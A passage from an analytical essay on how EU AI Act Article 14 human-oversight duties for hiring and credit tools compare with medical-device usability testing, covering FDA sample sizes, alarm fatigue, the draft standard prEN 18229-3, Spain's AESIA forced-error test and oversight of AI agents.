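That presumption comes from the standard and has no force in EU law. According to Greenlight Guru's *IEC 62366 Explained*, IEC 62366-1 was not on the EU's list of harmonised standards for devices in January 2026. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) added 14 entries in June, but IEC 62366-1 was not among them. Companies still use the standard as evidence of good current practice. The list has grown slowly. Casus Consulting (2026) counted 48 of the 277 requested standards on it in January, almost five years after the regulation took effect, and MedTech Europe's *New harmonised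 standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026) gives 65 by July. The AI Act's late standards are therefore not unusual in product-safety law.

### Why fifteen people

The US Food and Drug Administration gives the most specific advice on the final test. Its nonbinding guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a device for both nurses and patients at home would be tested with at least 30. The agency revised the guidance in August 2026, but mainly changed definitions and documentation, according to the consultancy Research Collective.

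There is a simple formula for choosing a sample size. If every user has the same probability *p* of running into a problem, the probability that at least one of *n* participants will do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 15 participants, a problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing, and one that affects one user in a hundred has a 14% chance. But the FDA points out that users differ and that nobody knows before the test how likely a problem is to affect a user. It relies instead on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience used the same software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each of several sizes and checked what share of the known problems each sample revealed.

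| Participants | Lowest share of problems found | Average share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Doubling the sample from 15 to 30 raises the average share of faults found by only about two percentage points, so 15 is a reasonable compromise between cost and thoroughness. But this result comes from one experiment with one piece of software, and testing a pump with rarer or subtler faults might require more people.

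The test is also meant to find the causes of errors, and FDA says it is not meant to measure how often they happen. Even if none of the 15 participants makes a particular error, up to about 18% of all users might, at the 95% confidence level. A test with 15 loan officers could probably reveal that an override button is confusing, but to estimate what share of wrong credit scores they miss, each of them would have to review many cases with planted errors.

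Testing cookie banners on fifteen visitors would have been enough to expose their main fault, since hardly anyone in the American experiment went past the first page. But a website that earned money from consent would have had no reason to act on the result unless a regulator required it.

### An infusion pump with a new screen

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a July presentation for manufacturers, gives the example of an implanted infusion pump that a physician programs from outside the body. The manufacturer wants to replace the programmer's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen and new icons. The change affects critical tasks, meaning tasks that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. Because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors, the agency expects a full report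 with a new test. If the manufacturer only enlarged the pump's reservoir, without changing how physicians program it, a written explanation would be enough.

If one of the critical tasks is entering a dose, the manufacturer's risk analysis might list "enters 10 instead of 1.0" as an error and an overdose as the harm, with a built-in dose limit as the control. The manufacturer needs evidence that each control works. It also has to look up known problems with its earlier pumps and with similar products.

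For the final test, the company recruits at least 15 physicians who do not work for it. They receive the training real customers would get, then take a break so that the test allows for what people forget. They then program the finished device in realistic conditions, with distractions if a clinic would have them. The moderator may not guide them or ask them to think aloud. Observers record errors and close calls, and interview the physicians afterwards about what went wrong.

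The test has no pass mark. If two of the 15 enter ten times the intended dose, the manufacturer has to find the cause, change the design and test the changed part again. FDA does not accept a promise to fix the fault in the next version, add training or rewrite the manual unless data show that the remedy works. If the manufacturer can't reduce the risk further, it must explain why and show that the pump's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

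At the end, the manufacturer has a description of the users and their workplace, the risk analysis, the results of early tests, the final test protocol, a record of every serious error and its cause, and an account of the remaining risks. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep this information even when they don't have to submit it. An inspector would learn much more from such a file for a credit-scoring tool than from a screenshot of the tool's override button.

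Another example from the same presentation is less encouraging for AI oversight. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions but does not change the interface. FDA asks only for a conclusion and a short summary, on the grounds that nothing has changed for the user. But the doctor's task may well have changed, because a better algorithm makes fewer mistakes, which may be harder to spot, and doctors who learn to trust it may check less carefully. If the same logic applied to hiring software, a provider could retrain its model every month and keep relying on an old usability test of the interface.

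### What the testing has achieved

Such testing probably prevents harm, but there is surprisingly little evidence that it has made devices safer. FDA reports that many manufacturers have found that testing reduces the need for design changes and costly updates after launch, but it gives no figures. This is plausible, since it is cheaper to redraw a confusing icon before selling 10,000 pumps than after. Measuring how much testing protects patients would require comparing injuries from similar devices with and without it, and hospitals may never recognize that use errors caused some injuries.

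### Alarm fatigue

There is much better evidence of one failure, alarm fatigue. Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure crosses a limit, and staff who hear too many alarms stop responding to them properly. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms in five intensive care units with 77 beds over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which the researchers put at 187 per bed per day (apparently counting only occupied beds). A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from them about every four minutes.

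Specialists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 alarms that correctly detected a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death in an American hospital that was widely reported in 2010. Monitors had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing the alarms. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites an FDA count of 237 deaths linked to neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004.

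Later measurements suggest the problem has persisted. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports averages of 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four units. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, report estimates that 72% to 99% needed no action. These shares depend on how "actionable" is defined. Klopfenstein and colleagues count an alarm as actionable only if staff treat the patient in response, which excludes an alarm that leads a nurse to check on a patient and find them well.

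All this happened although the United States has had usability guidance for devices since 2000 and the IEC standard was first published in 2007. Some of the monitors may be older designs, so the figures do not prove that testing failed. But there are good reasons to expect testing to miss this problem. A participant who spends an hour or two with a monitor won't become numb to its alarms as a nurse might over months of shifts. Manufacturers also tend to test their own products, while nurses hear alarms from many manufacturers' devices. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, observed a coronary unit for 40 hours and found that 199 of 426 alarms came from pumps, ventilators and other equipment besides patient monitors.

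Hospitals can also change the settings. The manufacturer had set atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, to appear only as text, but the hospital that Drew and colleagues studied had added an audible alert. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation turned out to be one of the main sources of excessive alarms. The manufacturer could have tested its own settings thoroughly without testing the ones nurses used. Article 14 divides responsibility between provider and deployer in much the same way.

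Attempts to reduce alarms have had mixed results. Ferreira and colleagues describe one study in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15% cut unnecessary alarms by up to 43%, and another in which adapting limits to each patient led to more alarms. Across studies, the effect on alarm numbers was small, and researchers rarely measured patient outcomes. Klopfenstein and colleagues add that nobody knows whether fewer unnecessary alarms would reduce fatigue, and that a validated questionnaire for measuring it has only recently become available. Hospitals therefore have far better counts of alarms than anyone has of cookie banners, but they have measured alarm fatigue almost as poorly as others have measured fatigue from cookie banners.

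Alarm fatigue is a closer comparison for AI overseers than consent fatigue, because it affects trained staff whose job is to respond. A provider might add a sensible, clear on-screen warning for every uncertain score, but a recruiter who sees 200 warnings a day, mostly about candidates with nothing wrong in their files, may well stop reading them.

### What hiring and credit tools lack

Device testing works best when everyone agrees on the right result. A physician who programs the pump either enters the prescribed dose or doesn't, so the manufacturer can define success before the test, as FDA recommends. A bank could also define success in advance if it tested staff on a loan application with the wrong income in it. But it is often a matter of opinion whether a recruiter should have invited a particular candidate to an interview, and a provider could choose test cases that make its tool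 look good.

Providers can find recruiters and loan officers to test at least as easily as device makers can find physicians who program implanted pumps, but they do not know how much time an employer will give these users. The device standard offers providers a possible excuse, because it treats consciously ignoring safety information as "abnormal use", for which the manufacturer is not responsible. A provider could say this about managers who reject candidates marked red without reading their applications. The excuse should fail if the provider could reasonably have discouraged the habit through the design of the screen, since the definition covers only behaviour that no such measure could control.

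Incident reporting is a bigger difference. Device manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities, and an overdose often produces symptoms that a doctor will investigate. Article 73 of the AI Act also imposes a reporting duty, which extends to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But somebody has to notice the breach, and a rejected applicant rarely learns that the software misread a CV, while the employer never sees how that person would have done the job. If a presumption of safety holds until contrary evidence appears, as in the IEC standard, a poor hiring tool could keep that presumption for years.

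Riskier devices also need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess them, whereas providers of hiring and credit systems will generally assess themselves. Outside assessment can be slow. According to the Commission's proposal to revise the device rules, there are 51 notified bodies for medical devices, and bottlenecks were so serious that the EU extended the transition period to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Adding thousands of hiring and credit tools to a system like that could delay them for years. But without outside assessment, a provider that skipped the test with 15 recruiters might not have to explain why until an authority asked for its file.

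## Turning Article 14 into a standard and a checklist

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, will probably have more influence than Article 14 itself on whether providers test hiring and credit software on real users. If the final version requires such tests, companies that want the legal benefit of following the standard will have to run them. Standards bodies sell the full text of the draft, which is about 29 pages long, but anyone can read its table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN.

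### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission, which for the AI Act went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. The national bodies then hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and afterwards vote. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only after that publication, as the Commission stressed in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

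The Commission first requested standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. The two organisations reported significant delays in September 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that covers ten areas and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. It also gave the organisations two months to update their work programme, which made the update due about a week before the standards themselves. They missed the 31 August deadline, and CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes the Commission as still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards afterwards.

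A single draft originally covered oversight, logging and transparency. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, that draft should have gone to public enquiry in February 2025. The committee later split it into three parts, and ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), a Serbian project page, lists the oversight part as a separate project from March 2026. DIN published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. BSI, the British standards body, also held an enquiry, and its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* showed four comments in early August. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the outcome, so outsiders cannot tell whether the comments will lead to small corrections or another long round of drafting.

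By October 2026 the Official Journal had listed only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, such as its design and testing procedures, but does not address whether a recruiter can spot a bad ranking. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. By July the committee had also published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet.

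EN 18286 took roughly a year to go from public enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the oversight standard would arrive around August 2027, about four months before Article 14 starts to apply to hiring and credit tools. Companies will have designed many of those tools by then. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace it again.

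The Commission can instead write its own "common specifications", which also create a presumption of conformity, or issue guidance, which does not. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but was considering guidance to fill the gap.

### What the Commission asked for

The request devotes two sentences to human oversight. They require the standard to contain oversight specifications that cover every element of Article 14. An earlier passage refers readers to the oversight section for sector-specific requirements, but the section contains none. The requirements may have been lost when the Commission revised the request.

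The Commission was more demanding on accuracy: providers must choose suitable metrics, declare them, and measure and validate them reliably. It could have asked for something similar on oversight, such as measuring the share of wrong outputs that overseers detect. The request's general part asks for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, so the drafters could have included a test of overseers, but the Commission did not require one.

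Before the Commission lists a standard, its officials compare it with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist says that requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and the standard should not interpret the law. A requirement for a stop button can easily meet these criteria. A requirement for oversight is harder to write, because a standard that explains when oversight is "effective" comes close to interpreting Article 14. Two groups of recruiters will also never produce identical results in a test of oversight, although researchers can reproduce the test's method.

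Another item on the checklist, which might have a larger effect, is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not an operator's competence or resources. This makes sense for a product standard, but how well someone oversees a ranking of job applicants depends heavily on their training and the time they have for each applicant. A standard could pass the review with a detailed description of the override button and very little about the recruiter's working conditions.

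The Commission appears to take these reviews seriously. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and objected to the level of technical detail, among other things. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, as sufficient for the Act's quality management duty, because the standard's objectives and concept of risk differed too much from the Act's.

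### Providers that assess themselves

Most providers of Annex III systems will decide for themselves whether they comply. Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes a procedure called internal control for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other uses on the list. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the product meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outside body has to review the documentation before the product goes on sale.

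Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers can use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. A listed oversight standard could spare these providers the cost and delay of an outside assessment, so they have a strong reason to follow it.

A provider of hiring software assesses its own compliance whether or not it follows the standard. The standard is mainly useful to the provider if an authority later asks why it considered its oversight tools effective. "We followed the harmonised standard" is a much better answer than an argument written after the fact, and it shifts attention from the recruiters to the standard. An authority can still act against a compliant system that endangers people's health, safety or rights, but it has to discover the danger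 first.

Self-assessment therefore makes the wording of the standard more important. If a clause lets the provider judge whether a test of overseers is appropriate, that judgment is made by someone whose employer would pay for the test. The Commission asked for procedures that work for both self-assessment and assessment by an outside organisation, but the same clause can be much stricter when an outsider applies it.

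### What the draft standard covers

The main part of the table of contents begins with risk management. A provider apparently has to identify what could go wrong, consider how quickly a person would have to react, and then select and document oversight measures. This order is sensible because an override button is useless if the harm happens before anyone can press it. Suppose a hospital system alerts a nurse ten minutes before it changes a drug dose. If nurses take an average of six minutes to notice the alert and five to check the patient's record, on average they intervene a minute too late.

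The title of the next subclause, on "overload and conflict", suggests that providers must consider overseers who have too much to do or whose duties conflict. An overseer who receives 200 alerts a day and needs three minutes for each has ten hours of work, before any other duties. Hospitals discovered this problem with patient monitors years after the devices went on sale, so it is encouraging to find it in a design standard.

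The draft divides oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review, in which someone examines outputs or decisions afterwards, such as a monthly sample of rejected loan applications;
- alert-triggered intervention, in which the system or a separate monitor calls a person when something looks wrong;
- continuous monitoring, in which someone watches while the system works, as with a surgical robot.

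The examples are illustrations, since the contents list contains only titles. No category is named after the most familiar arrangement, in which a person approves each output before it takes effect, though the drafters may have included it under another heading. If they did not, the standard will fit people who supervise a system better than employees who take part in individual decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR is concerned with those employees.

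Three subclauses on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer cover the conditions for doing so, "limitations on residual risk", and notifications that the deployer sets up. If the limit on residual risk were loose, a provider could ship a weak interface, write in the manual that customers must employ attentive staff, and count that instruction as an oversight measure. A strict limit would prevent this, which is the most convenient way for a provider to avoid the duty.

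Automation bias gets two subclauses, "awareness of automation bias" and "testing for automation bias". The second title is the most promising in the document, because Article 14 itself mentions only awareness. But the two subclauses together fill only part of page 21. Remote biometric identification, which was already the part of Article 14 closest to a rule, gets more space. Its rules run from page 24 to page 26 and include mechanisms to keep the two reviewers independent of each other. Those mechanisms could settle whether two officers who look at the same match on the same screen have verified it separately.

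Finally, the draft lists functions the overseer should have. In a system that proposes welfare payments, an official could *disregard* a proposal and decide from the file, *override* it by entering a different amount, or *reverse* a payment the system has already approved. A transition to a *safe state* would stop further approvals without losing the applications in progress. A provider can demonstrate each function with a screen recording, but the recording should follow the change through to the bank transfer, because refuse buttons on websites have often appeared to work without having any effect.

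### What the titles leave open

The contents list does not show whether providers must test for automation bias or are only advised to. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the choice of word could affect whether thousands of products are tested. The list also doesn't specify how many participants a test needs, who they have to be, or how many errors they may miss. "Testing" could mean an experiment with 15 loan officers or a developer looking through the screens for features that encourage overreliance.

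On workload, the drafters may likewise have set a method for calculating how many cases one person can handle, or they may only have asked providers to consider overload. A subclause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" could require extra safeguards for systems too fast to supervise, or it could mainly set out how providers should document why they have no such supervision.

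An annex at the end of the draft matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. It is worth reading first because the presumption of conformity applies only to what the standard covers. If the standard covered the override function but only part of the duty on automation bias, a provider could follow every clause and still have to show that it met the rest of that duty.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), written when oversight was still part of the larger draft, expected the standard to specify what the instructions for use should contain, including the competence that a deployer's overseers need. This would be a way around the Commission's objection to requirements on operators, because the standard would require the provider to write the instructions and Article 26 of the AI Act would require the deployer to follow them. But a provider that wants to sell to employers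 with busy, lightly trained staff would have a reason to set the required competence low.

### Spain's guide and its forced errors

Spanish companies already have a free guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. The version dated 10 December 2025 draws on a pilot scheme in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the AI omnibus. It shows signs of haste, since one passage describes it as a guide to transparency. But it includes a way to test overseers, which is more specific than most commentary on Article 14.

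One of AESIA's two running examples is a system that analyses families' applications for public aid and proposes an amount for each. A public official reviews each application, checks the proposed amount against the family's economic and social circumstances, and sets the final amount. The system should show the official, in plain language, how accurate its predictions of social exclusion have been and whether it treats similar families alike. It should also explain to families why it proposed that amount, or why they got nothing and what would have to change for them to qualify.

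AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode to test the official. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as a range of aid that does not fit a family's income. The official has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right range. The public body runs the exercise before it starts using the system and again as training. It analyses the answers to judge how well its staff can supervise. In the other example, a doctor has to catch an unsuitable insulin dose.

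This exercise resembles the planted errors that would show a bank whether its reviewers read the files, but AESIA allows forced errors only in test environments, because an error planted in real work might reach a real person. That caution is obviously right for insulin. For welfare payments, an employer could probably plant errors in real work and intercept them before any money moved, and it would learn more than from a test environment. Officials being tested are likely to suspect there are errors to find, and they don't have real families waiting. Passing the test can show that an official is able to notice a wrong amount, but it is weak evidence that they do so during a busy workday.

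AESIA also lets the company decide how hard the test is, because it does not specify how many errors to include, how subtle they should be, or what score is a pass. If an error makes an amount ten times too high, almost everyone will catch it.

The agency's recommendation on approvals is harder to put into practice. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. It is reluctant to recommend after-the-fact oversight because some effects on people's rights are hard to undo. The draft standard has a category for retrospective review, so companies may get conflicting guidance. AESIA's preference protects applicants if the official has time to think. Validating 10,000 applications at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, and officials at a public body that cannot spare those hours will approve applications much faster and much less carefully.

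### Thirty-two documents

The guide ends with a list of 32 documentation items, 20 for the provider, 11 for the deployer and one for both. Twenty-four concern how the system supports other parts of the Act, such as data governance and cybersecurity. For the forced-error mode, the list includes manuals that describe the function, but it does not include the overseers' results.

A company could therefore assemble the complete set while its staff missed every planted error. AESIA probably didn't intend this, since it tells deployers in the guide to analyse the answers and evaluate what people learned in training. But a busy compliance department works from the list at the end of the guide.

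AESIA refers companies to a separate self-assessment questionnaire that covers the key points of the requirements. It matters a lot whether such questions are about a system's features or the results of oversight. A provider can answer yes or no to "Does the system have a forced-error mode?" without involving an overseer. The deployer has to run the exercise to answer "How many of the planted errors did staff detect, and how many correct outputs did they change?" The first kind of question would be easier for a small company to answer and for an inspector with many questionnaires to review.

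The guide also recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did, which could be more valuable than any questionnaire. With these two entries for each case, an auditor can calculate the override rate, see which applicants benefited from changes, and select cases for a second opinion. The log cannot show whether the overseer was right, but nobody could begin to check that without it.

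### Checklists or tests

Langer and colleagues describe a choice between a checklist and a test with real overseers, and that choice comes up separately for each duty in Article 14.

| What overseers must be able to do | Checklist evidence | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | The manual describes them | Overseers can predict which cases the system handles badly |
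| Remain aware of automation bias | Staff completed a training module | Staff reject planted errors and leave correct outputs alone |
| Interpret the output | The screen includes an explanation | Overseers can say correctly what a score means |
| Override the output | There is an override button | Overseers use it on wrong outputs, and the final decision changes |
| Stop the system | There is a stop function | Overseers can stop it before the harm occurs |

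With a checklist, a small provider knows what to do and two inspectors are likely to agree. Checklists also suit functions that either exist or don't, such as a stop button, and a missing one is worth discovering before anyone recruits participants. But every entry in the middle column can be true of a system whose outputs nobody ever questions.

The cost of testing is a fair objection, but easy to exaggerate. Suppose a provider asks 15 loan officers to review 200 applications each, with ten errors planted in each officer's set. At five minutes an application, the study takes 250 hours of the officers' time and produces 150 chances to catch an error. That expense would matter to a small company, but it is modest compared with the cost of developing a credit-scoring product.

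The duty on automation bias shows how much the two approaches can differ. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier read the provision as requiring providers to enable awareness of the bias, and question whether the Act should have regulated the risk of bias directly. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also question how authorities could enforce a duty to enable awareness, and propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

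Referring to research would help a standard stay current, but research doesn't yield a single approved interface, so providers could cite whichever experiment supports the screen they already have. The draft's subclause on testing could be more useful if it requires providers to test that screen with the people who will use it.

Walter's proposal to test each high-risk use, and the proposal in The Parliament Magazine to include trials in conformity assessment, would make testing compulsory. Under internal control, though, the provider would still run the study, interpret the results and file them. A duty to disclose the main results to deployers also seems necessary. A bank could then compare two products by how many errors loan officers caught with each, and providers would have a commercial reason to improve that number.

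### Who writes the standard

The members of JTC 21 choose between "shall" and "should", but outsiders know little about them. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Under its code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* does name three people involved with the oversight draft, two from France and one from the Czech Republic.

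Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes to be made public. The Commission replied that, in a survey begun in March 2025, more than half of the committee's experts came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent. This gives limited reassurance, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and "independent" could include consultants whose clients are unknown. The share of experts also doesn't measure influence, since a company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years.

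Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions also take part, with EU funding. Each receives an average of between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for its work on all standards, not only AI. The small-business organisation leads the group responsible for risk and quality management. Equality bodies and children's rights campaigners participate too. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, but they cannot vote and do not draft the text.

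The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. Both points are true, but overseers also use the standards, and people who apply for jobs and loans live with the consequences. In the letter opening the inquiry, the Ombudsman noted that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones (European Ombudsman). Deciding how many errors an overseer may miss is one of those broader choices, because it requires weighing harm to applicants against the cost of preventing it.

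Secrecy is harder to defend once a standard has legal effects. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling covers only standards already listed in the Official Journal, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

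Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their work. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. The headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is fair as long as readers understand that the request isn't binding.

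The Commission had already rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that build AI systems. That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs each expert. If the committee published its members' affiliations and their objections to each clause, outsiders could see whether a test of overseers became optional because it was impractical or because the companies that would pay for it objected. Experts might speak less freely if the minutes were public, but the committee could record positions without attributing every remark.

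### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

The oversight standard is written mainly for providers, but some deployers will have their own form. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. An ordinary private employer with a CV-sorting tool does not have to do this assessment. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight according to the instructions for use, and the Commission's AI Office must supply a template questionnaire. JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on fundamental rights assessments, according to Portail Qualité.

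The template could cover some of what a product standard leaves out. If it requires only a description of oversight, a bank can copy the relevant paragraph from the provider's manual. If the bank has to state how many applications each overseer handles, how long they have for each, and who may change that workload, it must describe conditions that the provider cannot see. Those answers would also be easy to compare later with the system's logs. A bank that promised ten minutes per application but recorded an average of 20 seconds would have to explain the difference.

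### AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching, writing to people and changing records. Article 14 has no separate rules for agents. It applies if an agent's use is high-risk, and the oversight measures must suit the system's autonomy. But the article's wording fits a system that produces an output for someone to consider, and an agent may act on its output before anyone sees it.

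Suppose an agent handles 300 job applications. It reads each CV, asks the candidate a question, schedules an interview or sends a rejection, and updates the file. A recruiter who had to approve all four actions for each candidate would make 1,200 approvals, which at one minute each would take 20 hours that the employer bought the agent to avoid. Approving only the rejections would save most of that time and protect the candidates with the most to lose, but the recruiter would miss a misleading question that made a good candidate look unsuitable.

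The functions in the draft standard also become harder to provide. A recruiter can disregard a ranking, but once the agent has emailed a rejection, it is too late to disregard the decision, and software can't reverse the email's effect as it could a change to a database. Stopping the agent halfway might leave 140 candidates with an answer and 160 without one, so the provider has to decide in advance what counts as a safe state for a hiring process.

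A person can hardly watch an agent continuously when it works faster than anyone can read. Reviewing its actions afterwards may be too late, and alerts depend on something recognising a bad action. It may be better to limit what the agent can do. VDE reads the law as requiring constraints that the system cannot override, in line with the Act's preamble (*Recital 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The hiring agent could, for instance, prepare rejections but lack the technical permission to send them. A recruiter would still have to read them, but an unread rejection would wait in a folder instead of reaching the candidate.

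General-purpose agents also complicate the question of who is responsible for oversight. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of an existing AI system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that tells an AI office assistant to screen applicants may therefore have to design effective oversight into software it did not build. It can restrict the agent's permissions and keep a person in charge of rejections, but it will probably have no access to the agent's interface or the tests behind it. It also may not realise that it has become a provider.

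## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Vague legal wording was only one cause of bad cookie banners. Websites also earned money when visitors accepted cookies, visitors saw too many requests to read them, and the advertising industry wrote its own standard years before a court examined it. Article 14 of the AI Act is just as vague, so whether the GDPR's experience predicts how it will be met depends on how many of the other causes recur in banks, personnel departments and public offices.

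### What a company gains from the answer

A website usually earns more when a visitor clicks "accept" rather than "reject", whoever the visitor is. But a bank may gain or lose when its overseers accept the software's outputs, depending on which mistakes they would otherwise catch.

Suppose a bank's software approves 1,000 loans, refuses another 1,000 and gets 2% of each group wrong. A bad loan costs the bank €5,000, and a wrongly refused customer costs it €150 in lost profit. An overseer who costs €40 an hour and takes six minutes per file would check either group for €4,000. If the overseer catches half of the mistakes and makes no new ones, checking the approvals saves the bank €50,000, but checking the refusals brings in only €1,500. A bank that considered only its profits would check approvals carefully and barely check refusals, so the wrongly refused applicants would get no help.

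The GDPR's history is a poor guide to how banks will check loan approvals, though it is more useful for refusals. Employers resemble websites more closely than banks do, because they rarely learn that a rejected candidate would have done well. Providers have a similar problem because they sell recruitment software as a way to save time, and a screen that makes recruiters stop and think reduces that saving.

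A company can also gain a legal advantage by involving a human in name only. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for talk of human involvement that makes a system look better than it is. They note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to add one on paper. Article 14 contains no such exemption. Wilson and colleagues go too far in claiming that the GDPR's right of access covers only solely automated decisions, since people can ask for their data however a company reached its decision.

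### How many decisions each person faces

No single website could have ended consent fatigue, because its visitors would still have seen banners on other sites. An overseer may face several hundred outputs a day, probably far more than the number of banners anyone sees, so fatigue could be worse. But the employer sets the overseer's entire workload, and can fix the problem by hiring more people or sending them fewer cases.

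It can also stop reviewing individual decisions. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* gives the example of a system that decides employees' pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the overall results stay within a defined level of parity. This check can reveal discrimination but is almost useless for finding individual mistakes. If the software wrongly denies a 3% rise to one person in a group of 500, the group's average rise falls by 0.006 percentage points.

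Article 14 of the AI Act lets oversight measures vary with a system's risks and context, so a company with too many decisions to review can argue for monitoring only the totals. The GDPR gave companies no similar option for consent, because a website cannot ask a sample of its visitors to consent on behalf of the rest. Monitoring only the totals may be reasonable for sorting customer complaints, but in hiring, an applicant could be wrongly rejected without anyone having read the application.

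### A visitor with a preference and an employee with a task

An overseer's decisions can often be checked against a file, which is probably the most hopeful difference between the two duties. An employer can plant errors, count how many its staff catch, and retrain them. Websites could not test consent this way, because only the visitors knew what they wanted. Visitors also answered banners without training and while trying to do something else.

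Training achieves less than one might expect, though. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Green also cites a review in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Unlike website visitors, who were at least deciding about their own data, overseers decide about strangers and answer to a manager who may want cases handled faster.

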